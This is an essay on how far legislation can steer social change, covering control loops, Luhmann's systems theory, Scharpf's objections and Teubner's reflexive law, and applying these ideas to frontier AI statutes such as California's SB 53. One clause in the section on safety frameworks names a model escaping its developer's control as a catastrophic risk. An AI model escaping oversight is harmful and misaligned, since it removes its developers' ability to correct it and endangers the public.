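# How far law can steer social change, and what statutes on frontier AI can control

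## What does it mean for a statute to steer?

Steering by law is the deliberate use of legal rules to change conduct or conditions in society towards a stated goal. Legislators who lower a speed limit to reduce road deaths are steering, and so are legislators who make factories filter their smoke. Much of the law does not steer. The rules of contract and property allow people to make binding agreements and own things, but mostly let them decide what to agree to and what to buy. Unintended effects are not steering either. A tax on windows that leaves a country with darker houses has changed how people live, but nobody passed it for that purpose. Sociologists of law, legal theorists and students of regulation have argued for about two centuries over how much legislators can steer. The debate now extends to artificial intelligence, because several legislatures have recently passed statutes addressed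 to the companies that train the most capable models.

### Standard, monitoring, correction

A thermostat has a set temperature, a thermometer, and a switch that turns on the heating when the room is colder than the setting. Colin Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, drawing on earlier work by Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, describes every system of control as having three similar parts: a standard (a goal, a rule or a set of values), monitoring that compares what is happening with the standard, and corrective action when the two differ. In what Scott calls classical regulation, the standard is a legal rule. A regulatory agency, a government department or a self-regulatory organisation does the monitoring, and the corrective action is a sanction for breach.

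One body rarely does all of this. The United States is unusual in how often it hands the whole loop to a single agency. In most other OECD countries legislatures make the rules, while ministries, specialist agencies and private bodies share the monitoring. Only courts can impose formal sanctions there, once somebody brings them a case. Every handover is a place where the loop can break, and the socio-legal research that Scott reviews contains plenty of breaks. Monitoring is incomplete. Regulators and firms understand the same rule differently. Enforcement is patchy, and officials often negotiate a solution where the scheme on paper would have them impose a penalty. (Scott goes on to argue from this that much control in society runs through channels other than state law.)

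Monitoring has a subtler weakness. In Scott's wording, corrective action aligns the controlled variables "as they are perceived by the monitoring component" with the goal. A thermometer next to the radiator will show a warm room while the far corner is still cold, and the thermostat will switch off the heat. Regulators face the same problem whenever a firm can improve a measurement more cheaply than it can improve what the measurement is meant to track.

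In classical regulation, the standard is usually a rule rather than the goal itself. Legislators chose the rule because they thought obedience to it would advance the goal. For example, the goal might be fewer deaths, but the police measure speed. If the legislators were wrong about how the two are connected, even perfect monitoring and prompt sanctions will hold society to the wrong standard.

### The chain of effects

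Several steps lie between the words of a statute and a change in the world. Legislators enact a text, and officials, judges and the regulated firm's own lawyers interpret it. The firm may then change its conduct, which may alter what it makes or how people use its products. Those changes may prevent harm or cause it.

Each link can fail in its own ways. Scott gives an example for interpretation. Legislators attach criminal penalties to the breach of a regulatory rule, expecting the threat to deter. Criminal courts then apply the same principles as in any criminal case, which require the prosecution to prove intent and to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. These principles protect defendants, with good reason, but they often work against the purpose of the penalty. Firms then face a weaker rule than the legislators had in mind, even though the text has not changed.

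Losses along a chain also compound. Suppose that four steps separate a statute's text from the harm it targets, and that four fifths of the intended effect survives each step. About two fifths of the effect then remains at the end (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). No real statute loses a fixed share at every step, and at some steps the effect may disappear or reverse. Still, modest losses at each step can leave a statute's supporters disappointed although nobody along the way did anything very wrong.

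*Compliance* means that the people or firms with a duty under a statute fulfil it. *Effectiveness* means that the statute causes the outcome that legislators imposed the duty to achieve. A *side effect* is any other consequence of the statute, whether or not it was welcome or foreseen.

A hypothetical speed limit shows how one of these steps can succeed while another fails. A legislature lowers the limit on main roads through towns from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour to reduce pedestrian deaths. The text is very clear. The police know that cameras and speedometers err a little, so they stop nobody driving below 36, which makes 36 the limit in practice. Drivers then learn where the cameras are, brake in front of them and accelerate afterwards. The cameras record almost complete compliance, but the average speed along the road has barely fallen. The police interpreted the statute more or less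 as written, but drivers' conduct changed mainly in front of the cameras, so the monitoring could not detect the failure.

If a camera on every lamp post made everybody drive at 30, compliance would be complete, but the law's effectiveness would depend on what had been killing pedestrians. If most of them had died behind lorries reversing out of a depot at walking pace, the deaths would continue. Deaths might also fall sharply while nearly everyone still broke the law every day, if drivers who used to do 50 slowed to 38.

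Meanwhile, some drivers now take a back street that runs past a school, and buses miss their connections. The main road is quieter, and a café has put tables outside. These are side effects only because of the goal the legislature stated. If it had lowered the limit to reduce noise, the saved lives would be a side effect.

The three also differ in how hard they are to observe. An official can establish compliance by looking at what drivers do. To establish effectiveness, someone has to work out what would have happened without the statute, because deaths may have fallen for another reason, such as better brakes. Side effects, such as the traffic past the school, are harder still to observe. Monitoring in the control loop compares conduct with the standard, which doesn't cover side effects, so they go unrecorded until someone thinks to measure them.

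### Custom and legislation

Jurists have long disputed whether legislation can reshape society. In 1814 the German legal scholar Friedrich Carl von Savigny opposed a proposal to codify German law. According to EBSCO's *Friedrich Karl von Savigny*, he argued that law should grow out of the history of the people it governs and that legislators should not impose it arbitrarily. He still saw a role for legislation, mostly in recording norms that a people had already developed through custom and legal scholars had put in order, and in giving those norms definite form and compulsory force.

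Eugen Ehrlich turned a similar thought into a programme of research. He taught Roman law in Czernowitz, the capital of an Austrian province where Germans, Romanians, Hungarians, Armenians, Ruthenians and others lived side by side. *A Note on Eugen Ehrlich and the Production of Legal Knowledge* (Ziegert, 1998) describes his fascination with the gap between legal doctrine and the law as it operated there. In 1913 Ehrlich wrote that the centre of gravity of legal development lies "in society itself", not in legislation, legal scholarship or the decisions of judges. His term *living law* covers the rules that govern people's lives, whether or not any legal text contains them. One of his examples is a lease with so many restrictive clauses that anyone who reads it wonders how the tenant can move at all. Yet the tenant gets on very well, because people with practical affairs to look after want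 to deal peaceably with each other. Similarly, debtors pay first of all because they are anxious to keep their promises, and only secondarily because they fear sanctions. Ehrlich concluded that criminal law can achieve only what the forces already present in people allow.

The American sociologist William Graham Sumner put the sceptical case bluntly. He held that legislation must rest on a society's existing *mores* to be strong, using the word to mean its customs together with the belief that they serve its welfare. In his view, drink laws do not succeed when the countryside makes them for the city, or the city for the countryside. Writing in 1906 about the American South after the Civil War, he went further and said that the failed attempts to control the new order by statute had proved only that "legislation cannot make mores".

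The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal (1944), in *An American Dilemma*, quoted that passage to attack it as the old laissez-faire doctrine in modern terminology. If natural laws govern human relations, then a statute that agrees with them is superfluous and a statute that conflicts with them fails, which leaves very little reason to legislate. This criticism seems fair to the passage, where Sumner compares social change to a volcanic eruption that spectators can only watch, but it is less fair to his work as a whole. Ball, Simpson and Ikeda (1962), in *Law and Social Change*, re-examined his propositions and found that he had tried to specify the conditions under which law can bring about change. Some of these conditions concern the behaviour itself and how far convention has already fixed it. Others concern tactics, above all whether the law puts pressure on outward conduct. On their reading,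 Sumner's central idea was that people can always do what a rule demands, but cannot reliably think and feel as it demands. In the terms of the chain, he accepted that a statute can reach conduct but doubted that it can reach what people believe about their conduct.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, took the opposite view and gave the legislator the leading role. He judged every action, including "every measure of government", by its tendency to increase or diminish happiness, and in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* he described the object of his system as being to "rear the fabric of felicity by the hands of reason and of law". Vago, Nelson and colleagues, in a chapter on law as an instrument of social change, write that Bentham expected legal reforms to answer new social needs quickly and to restructure society. They add that for most of history society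 changed slowly enough for custom to remain the main source of law, which suggests that Savigny and Bentham were partly describing different conditions. They also report a growing recognition of law as an instrument of change in modern societies, in fields such as education, housing, race relations and environmental protection.

Bentham's test is stricter than his confidence suggests. A measure of government passes only if it tends to increase the community's happiness more than it tends to diminish it. The quiet street, the late buses and the traffic past the school all count, so showing that the statute reached its goal is not enough to show that it passes.

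Roscoe Pound, who became dean of Harvard Law School, belonged to both camps. He spoke of law as social engineering but also, as Ziegert notes, promoted Ehrlich's work in the United States. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller summarises Pound's 1916 address, "The Limits of Effective Legal Action", in *The Law's Precarious Hold on Life* (1969). Pound argued that law cannot solve every social problem. Legislators who call out its "rough engine" at every social alarm, he warned, can damage society and may end up destroying law's effectiveness for the tasks it suits. While Pound worried about law that overreaches and tries to force life into rigid forms, Fuller was concerned with law introduced where social life offers too little substance to sustain even modest legal demands.

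The disagreement is now narrower than it was between Savigny and Bentham. Pound wanted to use law as an instrument but thought it had limits, and Sumner, if Ball and colleagues read him correctly, also thought law could be an instrument within limits. They leave open where those limits lie and what causes them, and general reflections on custom cannot settle that for any particular statute. Savigny was also arguing about the private law of a whole nation, and Ehrlich largely about the dealings of neighbours, tenants and traders. A statute addressed to a handful of large companies in a young industry is a rather different case. Such companies have had little time to form settled customs that could obstruct or support legislation.

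### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators need a test that a company can apply to itself in advance, so they usually use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a proxy for its capability. California's statute sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and modification. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, explains that a company becomes a frontier developer under the statute once it has trained or begun to train such a model, and a *large* frontier developer if its annual gross revenue also exceeds $500 million.

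A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It typically covers which dangers the company tests for, what protective measures it takes and who inside the company makes the decisions. The California statute concerns catastrophic risks, with harms on the scale of 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. A model might contribute to such harm by helping someone make a biological weapon, for instance, or by escaping its developer's control.

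California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have statutes addressed to such developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first US state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's rules are part of its AI Act. The four differ in whom they cover and what they require. SB 53 clearly has the parts of a control system. Large developers must publish a framework, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office, and the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

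The chain of effects, however, is longer here than with a speed limit. A driver who obeys a speed limit is driving more slowly, but a developer that obeys a duty to publish a framework has only published a document. Publication does not guarantee that its engineers will test their models differently, that the models will become safer as a result, or that fewer people will be injured. The side effects of SB 53 are also disputed. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics argue its requirements could burden developers unduly and inhibit innovation, while supporters see the law as a necessary first step towards reducing serious risks. Both positions raise the questions of whether a statute of this kind can change the conduct it targets and whether it can contain its other effects.

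## Why did Luhmann hold that law cannot steer the rest of society?

Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), a German sociologist who began as a lawyer, traced the limits of law to the way modern society divides its work. Savigny and Sumner thought that legislation fails when it conflicts with the way people already live, but on Luhmann's account the limits hold no matter how well a statute fits local custom.

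Luhmann doubted political steering for most of his career. In 1971 he and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas published a book-length debate. Its central question, according to Kjaer (2006) in *Systems in Context*, was whether people could still hope for emancipation through rational political steering. Habermas wanted to revive that hope, and Luhmann thought it had lost its meaning. Luhmann's position hardened over the years, as the political scientist Fritz Scharpf noticed when he reread him for a public debate in 1988. In a contribution included in his *Ausgewählte Aufsätze aus den Jahren 1972 bis 2010*, Scharpf observed that Luhmann still weighed the difficulties of steering one by one in a 1981 book, but declared in the chapter on steering in *Die Wirtschaft der Gesellschaft* (The Economy of Society, 1988) that the political system "can only steer itself".

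### The argument step by step

1. Modern society consists of function systems, such as law, the economy, politics and science, and none of them stands at the top and directs the others.
2. Each function system works with its own two-valued code: lawful/unlawful in law, payment/non-payment in the economy, true/false in science.
3. Each system is operationally closed, which means that it produces its operations only from its own operations. It is also cognitively open, because outside events can set those operations off.
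4. A statute therefore reaches the economy only as a disturbance, and what follows from the disturbance depends on the economy's own code.
5. Steering is the reduction of a difference between an actual and a desired state, and a system can reduce such a difference only through its own operations.
6. Politics can therefore steer itself, but neither politics nor law can steer the economy, science or any other system.

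In Luhmann's theory, function systems consist of communications, not people. A pharmacist takes part in law when she checks that a prescription is valid and in the economy when she takes the money. Only her communications belong to these systems, and their codes determine which system each belongs to.

Luhmann took the idea of closure from biology, where *autopoiesis* (self-production) describes a living thing that makes its own components. Payments depend on other payments in a similar way, since people accept money because they expect to spend it. Judges decide cases using statutes and earlier judgments, and nothing becomes law merely because it is true or profitable. But closure does not mean isolation, since judges also need information about the world outside the courtroom.

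Luhmann distinguished two kinds of expectation. People adjust a *cognitive* expectation when events disappoint it. Someone whose 8:05 bus comes at 8:15 every day soon leaves home later. They keep a *normative* expectation even after somebody violates it. A shopkeeper who loses goods to a thief still expects customers to pay, and calls the police. Luhmann held that the function of law is to stabilise normative expectations over time. Legal decisions need both kinds. The judge has to learn from the evidence whether the accused took the goods, but does not treat the theft as a reason to abandon the rule against stealing.

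Closed systems can also develop lasting links, which Luhmann called *structural couplings*. Two linked systems regularly disturb each other, but neither controls the other. Scott mentions contract law, which in many countries fits market exchange reasonably well, and company law, which often fits how businesses organise themselves. According to the theory, they fit because law and the economy evolved together over a long time. When a builder and a customer sign a contract, a lawyer sees an obligation and an accountant sees a future payment. These readings agree often enough for daily business, although a court may still declare a contract void long after payment.

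The last steps of Luhmann's argument depend on defining steering as reducing a difference. A thermostat steers a room's temperature in this sense because it can switch the heating on and off. Members of parliament who want cheaper housing can compare rents with a target, but parliament itself can only debate and vote, and rents fall only when landlords and tenants agree on lower payments. In a passage that Scharpf quotes, Luhmann wrote that the self-steering of politics undoubtedly has enormous effects on society, but that these effects are no longer steering and cannot be steered either.

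Luhmann also had an argument from time. According to Kjaer, it holds that every system operates at its own pace, that simultaneous events cannot influence one another, and that a causal relation needs an interval between cause and effect, so relations between systems cannot be understood as causal. This seems weaker than the argument from codes, because there is such an interval when a legislature passes a tax in March and firms raise their prices in June. Kjaer adds that Luhmann had written about causality since his first publication in 1958, long before he adopted the theory of closed systems, and that the new theory gave him a final argument for rejecting it, as he had long wanted to do. In 1968 he interpreted the lack of causal determination as a freedom to select among causes and effects. Later he wrote that simultaneity is chaos, but Kjaer finds nothing in the theory that required this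 more pessimistic reading.

### A fine in a court, a company and a party

Suppose a parliament wants a cleaner river. It sets a fine of €2 million for any factory that discharges a certain solvent. A filter would cost the factory €1 million a year.

In court, the judges decide whether the fine is lawful. They check whether the substance is the one the statute names and whether the inspectors sealed the sample bottle. If the seal was broken, they may acquit, and the acquittal is legally valid regardless of the state of the river.

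In the firm's accounts, the same fine is a possible payment. If inspectors catch a discharging factory in one year out of ten, the expected cost is €200,000 a year, a fifth of the filter's price. An accountant who looks only at payments will advise against the filter, and may see little difference between the fine and a fee.

For a political party, the fine matters because it affects who governs. Scharpf describes the political code as government/opposition. Ministers announce the fine as proof of their resolve, the opposition calls it feeble, and both sides may have gained most of the political benefit before anyone inspects the river.

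Luhmann argued that the fine does not make the firm adopt parliament's purpose, even though nobody here has misread the statute or acted in bad faith. Hydrologists might correctly establish that the solvent level has not changed, but that finding alone would not oblige a judge to convict or a firm to buy anything.

The example also exposes a weakness in the argument, because the accountant is very predictable. If inspectors catch the factory one year in ten, the filter is cheaper once the fine exceeds €10 million (€1 million ÷ 0.1). At the present fine, the filter is cheaper once they catch the factory more than one year in two. A parliament that knows this can choose a disturbance that leads the firm to install the filter, even though the firm reasons only in payments. Parliament may still misjudge the firm, which might close the plant or find a cheaper way to hide the discharge.

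### The warning about overstrain

Luhmann also worried about the effect of steering on law itself, writing in 1986 that politicians' growing use of law as an instrument might produce "symptoms of overstrain in the legal system". The strain appears when cognitive considerations take precedence over normative ones.

Suppose that parliament, disappointed with the river, instructs the courts to punish a discharge whenever punishment would improve the water. The judges now have to forecast. They might convict in a dry summer, when the solvent collects, and acquit in a wet one, and they would have to revise their practice whenever hydrologists revised theirs. The river may benefit, but a factory owner can no longer tell in advance what the law forbids, and people who fish downstream cannot tell what they are entitled to expect. Luhmann thought that legislative programmes which try to keep up with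 social complexity end in vagueness, dependence on the situation and fluctuation. In the worst case, law would lose its separateness from the rest of society and with it the ability to stabilise expectations. (Damage to law itself is also one of the three failures in Gunther Teubner's regulatory trilemma.)

The warning applies to only some social engineering. Luhmann wrote that the need to combine the two kinds of expectation *may* limit how law can grow, but he denied that combining them was a hopeless contradiction. When a statute sets a fixed fine for a defined act, judges don't have to forecast anything. Parliament predicts the effects when it chooses the amount, and the court then applies the rule like any other. The statutes most at risk of overstrain are those that make judges responsible for pursuing the goal itself. This is a good reason to draft carefully, but it does not show that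 a statute with a purpose will fail to achieve it.

### Scharpf's reply

The debate took place on 12 September 1988 in Darmstadt, at the congress of the German Political Science Association, and Scharpf's contribution was published the following year. He first objected on empirical grounds that, if Luhmann were right, people ought to be astonished at how much works tolerably well. Despite all the protests, motorists could buy unleaded petrol once environmental policy required it. Schools introduced the "new mathematics" in response to political intervention and then abolished it. In Britain, efforts to contain health spending meant in practice that older patients went without organ transplants and expensive machines. Scharpf deliberately chose plain examples, which he called trivial, and he conceded that failed and abandoned attempts at steering outnumber successful ones.

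Scharpf's theoretical objection starts from the point that statutes and other policies are addressed to actors, most of them organisations, and not to the economy itself. Organisations have to speak more than one language, which is why companies have legal departments and large research organisations have a commercial director beside the scientific one. Industry was paying for almost 60 per cent of all research in West Germany, and its researchers had won some Nobel prizes, so it is hard to say whether a company laboratory belongs to science or to the economy. In the factory by the river, a lawyer, an accountant and an engineer eventually have to agree about the filter. Scharpf granted that departments like theirs often talk past each other, but he thought organisations could not have lasted without finding a workable way to deal with this.

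On this view, steering should succeed more often in some fields than in others. Scharpf expected it to have a relatively good chance where formal organisations dominate, because they depend on law and money and must respond to both. It should have a better chance still in fields that depend on public funds or legal privileges, such as health care and energy supply. The chance falls when firms covered by a statute compete with firms it does not cover. Strongly organised groups can also become negotiating partners with a veto over the measures meant to steer them. Renate Mayntz, a sociologist who had worked with Luhmann on an empirical project in the 1970s, found something like this in German health care, where reforms stalled more because organised groups resisted them politically than because the system was closed.

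Luhmann objected that theories built on actors rested on a blurred notion of the individual, which one could explain only by pointing at people. He also thought that anyone who pursues a purpose must pursue it against the rest of the world, and that this cannot go well, or at least not as the actor imagines. Scharpf agreed that no single actor steers a modern society. But several actors who each hold part of the power can take account of one another, and game theory shows that their mutual anticipation often leads to results that all of them can foresee, even if nobody likes them. Scharpf also thought Luhmann was inconsistent to reject theories built on actors while treating organisations as systems made of decisions, because whoever can decide can also bind themselves, which is most of what Scharpf meant by an actor.

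A defender of Luhmann could reply to the petrol example that the oil companies acted for economic reasons. The statute changed what they could sell, and they responded as sellers do. This is a fair description, and it leaves his premise about codes intact. But his conclusion that law cannot steer the rest of society still fails, because legislators wanted unleaded petrol at the pumps and got it.

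Mayntz and Scharpf returned to the argument in *Politische Steuerung* (2005), when they received a prize founded in Luhmann's memory. They recall that he had compared economic policy to the Hopi rain dance. They suggest that empirical researchers might have replied that they had seen political steering done, as an old Baptist said of infant baptism when asked whether he believed in it.

They also conceded that governments now steered their national economies towards precise goals less than they had three decades before, so the evidence had moved somewhat in Luhmann's direction, but they explained the change differently. Trade and foreign investment peaked on the eve of the First World War, fell when states closed their economies during the Depression, and regained the old level only at the end of the 1980s. In their view, governments had deliberately reopened the borders, above all by abolishing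 controls on capital, and had given up much of their leverage by doing so. Economists also brought the doctrine behind this policy to politicians. They argued for it in the press and moved into ministries and central banks, and a group from Oxford held what became known as a seminar for James Callaghan's Labour cabinet in Britain. Luhmann's theory has difficulty explaining this, because it looks like one system communicating with another, and the theory allows systems only to irritate each other.

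### Could any observation count against it?

Hubert Rottleuthner, a German sociologist of law, raised a different objection, that the theory resists empirical testing. Early in *A Purified Sociology of Law* (1989), he calls Luhmann a troublemaker and Luhmann's theory a "supertheory", and remarks that its terminology only sounds familiar.

Luhmann's theory can account for either outcome in the river example. If the solvent stays in the water after the statute, closure explains the failure. If it disappears, a follower of Luhmann can say that the economy processed the disturbance in its own terms and happened to produce filters. Scharpf ran into the same problem when he looked for counterexamples. Luhmann accepted that politics "influences" other systems, but Scharpf complained that Luhmann had never clearly distinguished influence from steering, although critics had often pointed this out.

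One possible defence is that codes and closure are descriptive tools, which should be judged by what they help researchers notice. Luhmann claimed that his account of law was empirically adequate because it took seriously how lawyers observe and describe law. *The legacy of Luhmann's sociology of law* (Fucci Amato, 2024) sets out to map ways of connecting systems theory with jurisprudence and empirical research. Another defence is that a theory of society as a whole does not have to cover individual programmes. Some of the programmes that Mayntz and Scharpf had studied succeeded and others failed. Luhmann chose to treat the successes as chance variation, while Mayntz and Scharpf chose to investigate the conditions behind them, and they saw no reason for either side to regret its choice.

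That seems too generous on one point. A vocabulary can be useful without being testable, but the statement that no statute can steer the economy is a claim about the economy, and anyone who makes it should be able to say what a steered economy would look like.

### Systems theory in the hands of lawyers

By the 1990s systems theory had spread well beyond sociology. Lepsius (1999), in *Steuerungsdiskussion, Systemtheorie und Parlamentarismuskritik*, examines its wide acceptance among German scholars of administrative law, whose discussions were beginning to reshape the constitutional framework. He traces how its premises enter legal arguments and criticises their use there. The title pairs the theory with criticism of parliamentarism, and the two fit together easily. If statutes cannot steer society, a parliament that tries to govern by statute looks naive, and jurists may feel entitled to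 give its statutes less weight and leave more to officials and negotiation.

The inference is unsound because a parliament's authority to legislate comes from the constitution and the election of its members, and doubts about the effects of its statutes do not reduce that authority. Luhmann's own premises offer a partial defence against Lepsius's complaint. If law and science are closed to each other, a sociological theory cannot settle what is lawful, and a lawyer who uses it to do so has misapplied it. Luhmann's warning about overstrain weakens this defence, because he said there what might endanger law, and lawyers could reasonably take that as advice.

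### How much the premises prove

This debate mixes two claims. The strong claim is that law cannot steer other function systems at all. The weak claim is that legislators cannot guarantee that those systems will respond as intended, because the response depends on operations that legislators do not perform.

The premises about codes and closure support the weak claim. If judges, accountants and party strategists each handle the fine in their own terms, then passing the statute does not determine what happens to the river, however clear the text is. A reader can accept this without accepting every detail of the theory, because Scharpf's multilingual organisations also have to translate, and sometimes do so badly.

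The strong claim needs a further premise. One candidate is Luhmann's definition of steering, which counts only a system's own operations. No system can then steer anything but itself, and unleaded petrol is not a counterexample. But this makes the claim true by definition, so it no longer bears on whether legislators can deliberately move conduct towards a goal. The other candidate is that outsiders cannot predict how a closed system will react. That would make steering impossible in the ordinary sense, but closure does not imply unpredictability. As Scharpf remarked, one need not speculate in currencies to work out how speculators will react to a political decision. Some reactions are easy to foresee and others are not, and telling them apart requires evidence about the particular field.

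Luhmann himself sometimes stopped short of claiming that law cannot steer the rest of society. In *Politische Steuerung*, reprinted in a posthumous collection (Luhmann 2020), he wrote that it makes little sense to ask whether societies or economies are steerable. Anyone who asks this must expect the answer no, but that only means the question is badly put. In *Einige Probleme mit „reflexivem Recht“*, which discusses Teubner's proposal for "reflexive law", he acknowledged that theorists had not yet sufficiently clarified how one closed system could regulate another, which is hard to reconcile with a proof that such regulation is impossible.

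Other systems theorists agreed that function systems are closed but did not share Luhmann's pessimism about steering them. In *Formas de autoorientación de la sociedad*, a translation of a 1993 chapter, Willke (2016) argues that function systems become more closed and more dependent on one another at the same time. Each system reacts only to what matters by its own criteria, but it must react to that. In an example Willke takes from Luhmann, the economy has to react to a scientific discovery as soon as somebody can make money from it. Willke rejects hierarchical control, but he thinks it is still possible to intervene in the context in which a system makes its own choices.

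Even if only the weak claim is true, legislators need more than a clear text and obedient courts. Someone also has to know how the people under the statute will reason about it. A parliament that raises the fine to just over €10 million is relying on an estimate of what a filter costs and how often inspectors come, and both can change after the vote.

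## Does reflexive law escape Teubner's regulatory trilemma?

Gunther Teubner, a German professor of private law, adopted most of Luhmann's theory but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He thought legislators would need to know less about a field if they stopped prescribing results and instead shaped how the people in it reach their own decisions. He developed the idea in the early 1980s, partly with Helmut Willke, and called such law *reflexive law*.

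### Formal, substantive and reflexive law

In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law*, Teubner (1983) distinguishes three kinds of law, two of which he took from the sociologist Max Weber. *Formal law* consists of general rules that trained lawyers apply by deduction. It marks out areas in which people may do as they like. *Substantive law* is the law of the welfare state, and legislators use it to pursue goals, mostly by correcting what markets produce. *Reflexive law* is also a form of intervention, but in Teubner's words it "retreats from taking full responsibility for substantive outcomes".

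If a dairy farmer sells all her milk to one supermarket chain, a judge applying formal law asks only whether they agreed on the price. Under substantive law, the legislature might fix a minimum price, or a court might strike out a harsh term. A legislature using reflexive law might let farmers negotiate together and give a hearing to other people affected by the chain's buying policy, then leave the price to bargaining.

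Teubner's case against substantive law relied on both Habermas and Luhmann, although the two had been opponents since 1971. Habermas argued that officials work with models of the economy that are far too simple to manage it. He also argued that governments that take responsibility for market outcomes need public loyalty for their economic decisions, but cannot create the beliefs that would secure it. Teubner took from Luhmann the idea that function systems have become too complex for any of them to control another.

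He then applied this to the work of the Berkeley scholars Philippe Nonet and Philip Selznick. They expected formal law to give way to "responsive law", which would be both more purposeful and more open to participation. Teubner argued that this combination was unstable because the purposeful part would run into the limits that Habermas and Luhmann had described, while the part concerned with procedure and participation had a future. None of this is evidence that welfare-state programmes fail. Teubner himself called his result "merely hypothetical" and said it needed strong empirical testing.

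### The three failures

Teubner's *After legal instrumentalism?* (1984) turned these worries into the regulatory trilemma. The paper argues that regulation can succeed only while both law and the regulated field keep producing their own operations, and that legislators who overstep this limit fail in one of three ways.

People in the regulated field may carry on as before, and they and the lawyers may ignore each other. Chile had this sort of problem with the Convention on Biological Diversity. It relied mainly on protected areas, which it created through ownership, easements (limited rights over someone else's land) and administrative rules. Water and animals cross the boundaries where an owner's rights end, but the policy gave neighbours little reason to cooperate over the ecosystem they shared, and property law had no concept for a shared ecosystem.

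A statute can also have a strong effect but damage the field it was meant to help. Following Habermas, Teubner wrote that welfare-state law in fields such as schools and welfare services either does not work or works but destroys traditional patterns of social life. Suppose a statute pays for home care, but only by registered carers who record each visit. An old man whose neighbours used to cook for him now gets a reliable hot meal from a stranger, and the neighbours stop visiting. The statute has achieved what the legislature wanted, but officials cannot restore the neighbours' habit of looking after him.

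The third failure damages law itself. Weber had already seen this begin in contract law, where legislators and judges increasingly examined the content of agreements. He expected the precision of judicial opinions to suffer badly if sociological, economic or ethical argument replaced legal concepts. For example, a judge who may cancel a sale because the price is unfair has to decide what price is fair. Two judges may well disagree, and traders can then no longer tell which of their contracts will hold.

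The trilemma classifies failures, but it does not imply that every statute aimed at an outcome will suffer one. Unleaded petrol reached the pumps in West Germany without ruining the oil industry or the courts, and Teubner could say that the legislators had stayed within the limit. But the limit is hard to find beforehand, and legislators who discover it only when a statute fails can use the trilemma to describe the failure but could not have used it to avoid the failure.

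### Rules about who decides, and how

Collective bargaining is the clearest of Teubner's examples. Labour law largely determines who may bargain, what procedure they follow and what powers each side has, but leaves the two sides to negotiate the wage. Legislators who want higher wages can strengthen the unions, for instance by widening the right to strike, but the unions may use that strength to seek shorter hours instead. Reflexive law generally relies on norms of this sort, which concern procedure, organisation and *competence* (who has the power to decide what).

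Consumers are harder to organise than workers. Germany has semi-public bodies that inform and represent them, such as Stiftung Warentest, which tests products, and the consumer advice centres. The idea is that parliament makes sure somebody can speak for consumers, rather than deciding for itself what they want. Teubner admitted that this was a shaky example. He wrote that the strategy "necessarily fails" where inequalities of power and information persist despite the attempt to even them out.

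For such cases, where real bargaining has broken down, Teubner suggested that judges could use broad standards such as "good faith" to work out what a functioning process would have produced. He conceded that this could easily turn into a moral appeal, and that judges might not know enough to do it. A judge in this position looks a lot like the judge with the unfair price, so the fallback leads back to the third failure.

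Teubner also wanted to apply reflexive law inside companies and associations. Legislators would prescribe internal structures that force managers to deal with outside conflicts as part of the organisation's own decisions, and an "organizational conscience" would replace some outside control. Statutes that have AI developers write their own safety frameworks are based on a similar hope. The weakness of the consumer example is more serious here, because an ethics officer depends on the employer for her salary and cannot call a strike, as a union can, when the employer treats negotiations as a formality.

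Teubner regarded deregulation as a rival policy to reflexive law. He described schemes in which the state hands public tasks to private or semi-public bodies, prescribes who may take part in their decisions, monitors their behaviour and changes the arrangements if they are not accountable enough. In practice the two policies proved easy to confuse. Zumbansen (2008), in *Law after the welfare state*, argues that the search for alternatives to state regulation soon led to far-reaching privatisation and deregulation in both the United States and Germany. Arguments for a more socially responsive law became arguments for private autonomy. This does not refute Teubner, since governments that leave out the monitoring and correction have not followed his proposal. But these are the parts most easily left out, because self-regulation can look much the same without them.

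### Blankenburg asks what is new

Erhard Blankenburg, an empirical sociologist of law, attacked the article soon after it appeared. According to Teubner (1984) in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, Blankenburg thought it immodest to read observable changes in law as a stage of social evolution. He argued that scholars should speak of tendencies and look for countertendencies, because otherwise they project their own preferences into the future and call the result "responsive" or "reflexive" law. He also said that procedural law was nothing new, and suspected that the crisis of regulatory law was mostly a "dominant German view".

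Teubner replied that by evolution he meant variation, selection and retention, not progress towards ever higher stages. These processes take place inside law and interact with similar ones elsewhere in society. He granted that procedural law had existed for centuries. The open question, in his view, was which procedures suit fields that follow a logic of their own. In a footnote he added that concepts such as reflexive law are not theories about law but "strategic models" that give lawyers criteria for changing it.

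Teubner concedes more in the footnote than in the main text. A year earlier he had written that reflexive law "may emerge as the dominant form of post-modern law", which sounds like a cautious forecast. A strategic model is a recommendation, and no trend in legislation can prove it wrong. Blankenburg was therefore at least partly right that the concept expresses a preference. That does not make it a bad concept, but it has to be judged by its results.

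In the rejoinder, Teubner also wrote that legislators usually picture a straight line from goal to legal programme to changed behaviour. If other systems are closed, law can only stimulate their self-regulation from outside and cannot, in principle, control it. His most useful practical suggestion is that two systems can still treat each other as *black boxes*, a term from cybernetics for devices whose inner workings an observer cannot see. Each observes how the other responds to its actions. Over time, the regularities in their relation become visible, even though their inner workings stay hidden.

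This weakens his own case against law that aims at outcomes. A finance ministry that has raised the duty on diesel five times and watched sales after each rise can roughly predict what a sixth will do, even though it has no access to drivers' thoughts. Steering in the ordinary sense requires only such a regularity, and ministries can use it to aim at results as well as to design procedures.

### How one system could reach another

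In *Law as an Autopoietic System* (1989, English translation 1993), Teubner tried to explain how regulation could work at all between closed systems. He named two mechanisms. *Information* is the picture of the outside world that lawyers build within law, such as a court's idea of how a company makes decisions. *Interference* occurs when one event belongs to several systems at once, as signing a building contract belongs to both law and the economy. People with roles in more than one system also create it. Teubner came quite close to Scharpf by listing communication through organisation as a further route, since a ministry can write to a company and get an answer, although politics as a whole cannot write to the economy.

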